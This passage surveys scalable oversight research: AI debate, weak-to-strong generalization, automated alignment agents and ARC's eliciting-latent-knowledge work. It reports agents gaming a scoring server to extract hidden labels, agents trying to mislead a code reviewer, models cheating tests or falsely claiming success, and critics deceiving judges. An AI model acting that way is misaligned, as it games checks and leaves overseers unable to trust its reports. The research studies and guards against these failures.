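Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a text that a weaker judge could not see. Judges were more accurate than under consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see the whole problem, as in many of these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge rather than from better checking.

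In their own experiment, a strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge had access to all the information, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The gains below are percentage-point improvements over a version without the critic, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

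| Task | Debater (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings with no gain. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute, but Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters and tested only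 five pairings.

People seem to gain more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

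Random guessing would score 50% on these questions, so a person who has read one debate is still a poor judge. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting. They also report that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

Skilled persuasion remains a danger. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used a more manipulative style. This style moved the verdicts of 369 participants towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only manipulations that had also swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulative styles may have a smaller effect on average.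 But training would select for effective styles in much the same way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can mislead a judge just by choosing how to frame true statements.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments tested a judge on finished debates. The original proposal was to train systems on the judge's verdicts, which gives them many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model this way on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model that did not change during training and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the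 correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy is more important than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

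The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate can evidently reduce reward hacking by the system that proposes answers, but the critic may start reward hacking instead. A designer who notices this can change the rules, as Kenton and colleagues did, but it is harder to notice when nobody knows the right answers.

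### How far a weak overseer can reach

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. The study used four games and measured ability on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would score about ten points for every one the opponent scored.

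| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. The chances fall further as the system becomes stronger. Debate does best by a wide margin, but an overseer that fails about half the time would not be enough on its own for a system whose mistakes could be disastrous. The estimates come from particular games and models, so the decline is more informative than the exact percentages.

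### A safety case, and theorists from outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Irving worked after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has asked what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses this by outlining a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It starts from a claim about a system's safety and divides it into smaller claims that together would support it. As Elasky and colleagues summarise the argument, debate has to supply a trustworthy reward, training has to converge, the system has to explore enough possible behaviours during training, and obfuscated arguments must not defeat the judge. The sketch concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". The gaps in it became the basis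 for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases keep too little of the substance of the engineering practice they are named after. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which is partly about how to train a system, but the sketch is a research plan that no developer could yet use to approve a system.

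AISI also launched the Alignment Project in 2025, a fund to bring researchers from established fields such as complexity theory and game theory into alignment. Debate suits this purpose because many of its open problems are ordinary mathematical questions about protocols. For example, the theorists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, of Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found an error in the main theorem of an early version of prover-estimator debate. They corrected the definition of stability and became co-authors.

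*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate a judge has to read. For every question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit with s components can compute the answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 bits for a billion components. The judge would have to read those bits without error, and nobody knows how to put an argument in ordinary language into a form where reading so few bits is enough. The result also connects debate to an old problem in complexity theory, because a proof that certain questions in P require the judge to read even slightly more than the known minimum would establish new limits on what small circuits can compute.

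## Superalignment: using AI systems to do alignment research

In debate and amplification, AI systems help people judge answers, but people still do the research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to hand much of the research to AI too. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more and more capable systems, up to superintelligence. OpenAI named the team Superalignment, and the word soon came to mean the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent.

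The attraction of the plan is that people would have to align only the first automated researcher themselves. If it were about as capable as they are, they would have some chance of checking its work. OpenAI listed three steps for getting that far:

1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. AI systems would help to evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
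2. Validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal computations.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In its announcement, OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply. MIRI's 2014 agenda started from the opposite assumption, that people first needed a mathematical theory of agents.

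The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and by August several of the team's other researchers had left too, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner (Fortune, 2024). Leike moved to Anthropic, where he and Kirchner returned to the idea of automated alignment researchers.

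### Weak supervisors and strong students

In December 2023, while the team still existed, it published an experiment on the first step of the plan. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test, so they put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. For each task they did the following:

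1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called this score the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

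performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The fraction of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

The student can do better than its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels. A fluent French speaker who sees a beginner's corrections of French sentences will soon realise that the job is to find grammatical errors, and can then do it better than the beginner. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model trained on enormous amounts of text would likewise need the labels only to identify which of its abilities to use.

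In almost every case the student did outperform its supervisor, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, often over 50% with better supervisors | Rewarding confidence, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
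| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Letting the student first read the answers without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

An extra term in the objective rewards the student for confident answers, even when they disagree with the label. This makes the student less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. No method worked well on all three tasks.

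Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task that matters most for alignment because RLHF relies on a model that does this. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without improvements. They measured only the preference model's accuracy and didn't train a chatbot to score well on it. Reward hacking, in which the chatbot learns to exploit the preference model's errors, would start during that training.

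When the gap between the two models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 points more on the preference task, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also advises against training the student for too long and finds that a poor supervisor limits how good the student can become.

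Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiment differs from the real problem. The first is that copying the supervisor may be much easier for future models. A model trained on human writing gets very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give instead of the right one. The student models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating their small supervisors, and the larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than the smaller ones did.

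The second difference is that the student models had probably been trained on similar questions. Their training text included, for instance, simple science questions much like those in one of the tests. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in any text, and it might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly checked this with image classifiers. A strong network that had been trained without labels before the experiment still did much better than the weak one that supervised it. Even so, both differences probably make the results better than they would be with a superhuman model, so the poor result on preferences is easier to trust than the good one on language questions.

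OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced a code release and $10 million in grants for research on superhuman alignment. Graduate students could now work on the problem with small models and measure progress by a single number, as on any benchmark. This also made the problem suitable for AI agents to work on.

### Giving the problem to agents

At Anthropic in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on weak-to-strong training (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the student had 4 billion. The student's main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum.

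Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and their best method recovered 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000. Another of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, rewarded the student for preferring the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared. A model can check this consistency without any labels.

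The agents did better when Wen and colleagues gave each a different, loosely described research direction. Without this, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new subjects. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding (quoted in Import AI, 2026), while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement of half a percentage point was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to get the larger model to express its preferences, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

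The agents also cheated. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server and get a score back. By changing only one prediction and checking whether the score went up, an agent could learn the correct label for that example. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On the coding task, where they had to judge whether a program was correct, they ran the program. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence, since the agents had developed the methods on other data.

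### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Other Anthropic projects used agents to correct known faults in models. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that retrains language models to reduce problems such as political bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a larger study later in the year. They chose ten failures for which public benchmarks exist:

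- sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, hallucination and hiding uncertainty
- reward hacking and power seeking
- social bias and violations of privacy
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every method they tried got the same training budget of about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip. The agents could not use answers from Claude or any other stronger model as training data.

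Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the distance to a perfect score that a method covered on each of three to five benchmarks. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on one easy benchmark. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that covers 90% of the distance on one and none on the other scores √(0.9 × 0) = 0, while one that covers 40% on both scores 0.4.

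They tested whether the improvements generalised in three ways. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a test in which an AI auditor invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns, the methods helped with almost every failure. Some of the unseen benchmarks were stricter tests of generalisation than others. The one for power seeking used other text games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection used a new setting in which the model uses tools.

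For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

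Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and human researchers, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents also tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. A method scores zero if it damages the model's general ability or fails to improve even one benchmark, and a researcher who saw that score might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues think their result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

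Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. Wen and colleagues did find that assigning directions helped, but their directions were deliberately vague. When they gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, performance got much worse. Agents may benefit from being spread across different directions but not from being told exactly what to try.

The methods may have reduced the models' general ability more than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at knowledge questions, arithmetic or following instructions, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures.

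A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. The reviewer and the monitor's final check both used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have missed the same things.

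In another test, closer to what OpenAI had in mind in 2023, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet 5, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that Chen and colleagues report.

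### Whether iteration can catch the mistakes

OpenAI's plan depends on each generation of AI researchers aligning a slightly more capable one, with people and agents correcting mistakes along the way. The Anthropic studies give this some support. Wen and colleagues caught the cheating, and when a method failed to carry over to a production model, they found out without serious harm.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI, the UK institute that studies debate, argue that this won't be enough. They argue that even honest agents that don't sabotage the research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

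The agents and the humans working with them would eventually have to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't measure this directly by putting a powerful system somewhere it could do serious harm and watching what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how strong it is. These judgements have no clear standard of correctness, and people may make systematic errors in them.

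Human scientists make errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That error lasted for decades but did little harm. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, someone may deploy it, and the first sign of the error could be a catastrophe.

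Combining many correct studies can also go wrong. Suppose researchers run ten tests on a scheming system, and each has a 10% chance of missing it (these numbers are invented). If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten fail if it is. The chance that they all miss the system is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher, even though each test still has a 10% chance of missing it.

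Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model share many blind spots because they share the same training. Agents can also produce more papers than anyone has time to check. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and agents make some mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often reviewers miss such errors, but they cite evidence that models already behave badly when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those cases were easy to catch because the testers knew that no solution existed.

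Iteration is useful while AI systems are weak enough that people can recover from mistakes. But each generation would help decide whether the next is safe, so an unnoticed error could lead to others.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for research that people can't check: scalable oversight, and generalisation from tasks that people can check. These are the two parts of the first step in OpenAI's plan, so people would have to make a lot of progress on alignment before they could safely automate the rest. Wen and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let agents move on to problems that have no score. But it is hard to know when someone has found one, because a method that works wherever researchers can check the answers may still fail where they can't. Existing forms of debate don't solve the problem of combining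 pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

The objection is more serious for some kinds of work than for others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (running experiments towards a given aim), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular system more aligned). It counts benchmark design as conceptual research. By this division, the agents in the Anthropic studies did empirical and direct work, while people did the conceptual work of choosing what to measure.

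Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate empirical research in any case, because it needs much the same skills as making AI more capable, so he thinks it is more useful to prepare better measures for the agents to work on. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress, but he thinks that if people managed to automate it well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved. He also warns that researchers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Choosing the highest-scoring system could then mean choosing a worse one.

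Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to automating conceptual work. It also applies to some extent to other research, because an agent running an apparently routine safety test still decides which behaviours to look for and how to describe what it finds. To measure the problem, they suggest having agents continue real research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known ones. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them.

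### Super co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers in China, use the word superalignment more broadly in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They start from OpenAI's question of how to make much smarter systems follow human intentions, but they object to aligning only the AI. They argue that people and superintelligent systems will live in one society, and that both should shape its values, which will change over time. They also doubt that weak-to-strong training would work on a real superintelligence, which might resist its teachers or have no reason to keep learning from them.

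Their proposal has an external and an internal part. In the external part, automated tools detect differences between a system's values and people's, explain where these come from and correct them, while people make the final decisions. The internal part is meant to make a system care about people without supervision, by giving it a sense of self, the ability to understand what others think and feel, and empathy. They compare this to the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace to mothers' care for their young. In their view, RLHF can't make a system moral, because a system without a self doesn't understand the rules it follows.

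Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the internal part carries a risk, because a system that understands people well can also deceive and manipulate them better. This is one reason they want to keep the external checks. But those checks face the same difficulty as the Superalignment team's, because people would have to distinguish a system that cares about them from one that has learned to appear caring.

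Under OpenAI's definition, a system has failed if it changes what people want to reduce resistance to its own goals. Co-alignment, however, lets both people and AI systems shape the values, and it counts some changes in human values as a sign of success. This adds another problem, because people would need a way to tell changes they would endorse from changes a persuasive system had talked them into.

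## The Alignment Research Center's agenda: finding out what a model knows

Weak-to-strong training depends on the stronger model already knowing things that its supervisor does not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for ways to make a model report such knowledge honestly. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract among AI safety organisations. Its researchers want methods that keep working however capable a model becomes, and they reject many ideas by reasoning about them on paper.

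### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond. The diamond is in a building full of machinery, which its owner can watch through a camera but cannot operate himself. The main part of the system is a predictor, which uses the footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best.

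Some of these actions might lose the diamond even though the camera still appears to show it. The system might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The owner could install more cameras, but a more capable system might still fool the owner.

A network that predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They add a second output to the network, called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also be honest about scenes they cannot follow.

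At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's calculations and reports it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that.

| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
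| The system stops a thief at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so training on that score doesn't favor the honest one. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistake.

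The direct translator may also be hard to describe because of the ontology identification problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space but have no variable for "the diamond".

### One plausible failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a case in which this training would produce a dishonest reporter, and the builder may argue that the case is implausible or inconsistent. If the case holds up, the builder has to propose something else. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, but the failure has to be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly.

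They chose this standard because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. It also lets them work quickly, since a breaker needs only an argument and a simple example. In most of their examples the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a method that works on them should fail on a Bayes net.

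One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes herself, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that gives the observer's opinion gets this scene wrong, so training should favour the direct translator.

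The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It does as well in training as the direct translator. But if the system later attacks the camera using a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter will indicate that the diamond is safe.

The builder could then use AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate or amplification, to teach people what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and competent. Even so, training a network may be a cheaper way to gain knowledge than doing science. A network that predicts how proteins fold could cost far less to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of building the system, and within that limit people might never learn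 everything the system knows.

A different proposal penalises the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait for the camera's final picture, which comes last. The breaker imagines a thief who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and who will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is settled could often finish before the direct translator, and it would miss this theft.

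ARC also offered prizes for outside proposals. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit what a person can see.

Christiano and colleagues found none of their proposals sufficient, although some narrowed the range of cases in which training would produce a dishonest reporter. In 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

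### Estimating behaviour from structure

ARC's later work is about what it means to explain a computation. If people understood why the predicted footage normally shows a diamond, they might notice when the same picture had a different cause, such as a fake. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

A small circuit illustrates the kind of explanation ARC wants. It has three independent inputs, a, b and c, each on half the time, and it computes

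(a AND b) AND (a OR c)

The first part is on 1/4 of the time and the second part 3/4 of the time. If we assume they are independent, we multiply the two numbers and estimate that the output is on 3/16 of the time. But both parts use a. Whenever the first part is on, a is on, so the second part is on too. Accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/4, which is exact.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its title from the first step, which is to treat two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to. Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they cannot settle by proof. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so if n and n + 2 are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. The same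 reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by 1, but there the presumption fails because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that can do this in general, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, it would always give an answer and revise it when someone points out a connection.

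It is easy to design an estimator whose estimates are inconsistent. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. An estimator that always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible values would assign a probability of 1/2 to both being 1. It would also assign 1/2 to each of the other three combinations, so its probabilities would add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

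### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on many random inputs, but this takes far too long if the failure is very rare. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center, gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. But if the conditions have a common cause, as the two parts of the circuit have a common input, the probability of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million.

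ARC wants to use such estimates in training. A detector would label outputs as catastrophic. Developers would search for inputs that make a catastrophe more likely and train the model to make it less likely. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

In most interpretability research, people try to understand parts of a network themselves. ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A program would use them to calculate the estimate.

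Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around the matching sampling principle. Suppose a developer can afford to run a network n times. The average of n random outputs has an expected squared error of Var(M)/n, where Var(M) is the variance of the network's output. The principle holds that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let an estimator achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ Var(M)/n

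in about the same time, by reasoning from the network's structure. In this simple form there is a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. ARC closes it by asking many related questions about the network, chosen at random, and requiring the error to be small on average.

An example shows why this might be possible. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, and a simple argument suggests its output should be on half the time, but it is actually on 49% of the time. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. An estimator that works from the circuit's structure has to find the reason for it. Perhaps some parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the small example. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the output happens to be on for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case there is no deeper reason, but the estimator can check every combination in fewer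 steps than the 10,000 samples would take.

ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, and then 100 test inputs all give an output of 1. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because the tests change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, and it stays at 0 for the rest. A deceptive model might behave well on just the kind of inputs that its developers test, which is a reason for this caution even though it would seem absurd for an ordinary program.

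### Results since 2025

In 2025, ARC found mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton described earlier work in which methods that use a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did.

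In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that were significantly better than random sampling for wide, simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out approximate statistics for each layer, such as averages and correlations, from those of the layer before, without running the network on any particular input. The 2022 paper already contained the general method, and the improvement came from new details. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms.

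The networks in this result have random weights, so they have not learned anything. Trained networks behave in ways that would be extremely unlikely in a random network. To deal with them, ARC relies on a "no-coincidence principle", the belief that whenever a computation does something very unlikely according to simple heuristic reasoning, there is a structural reason.

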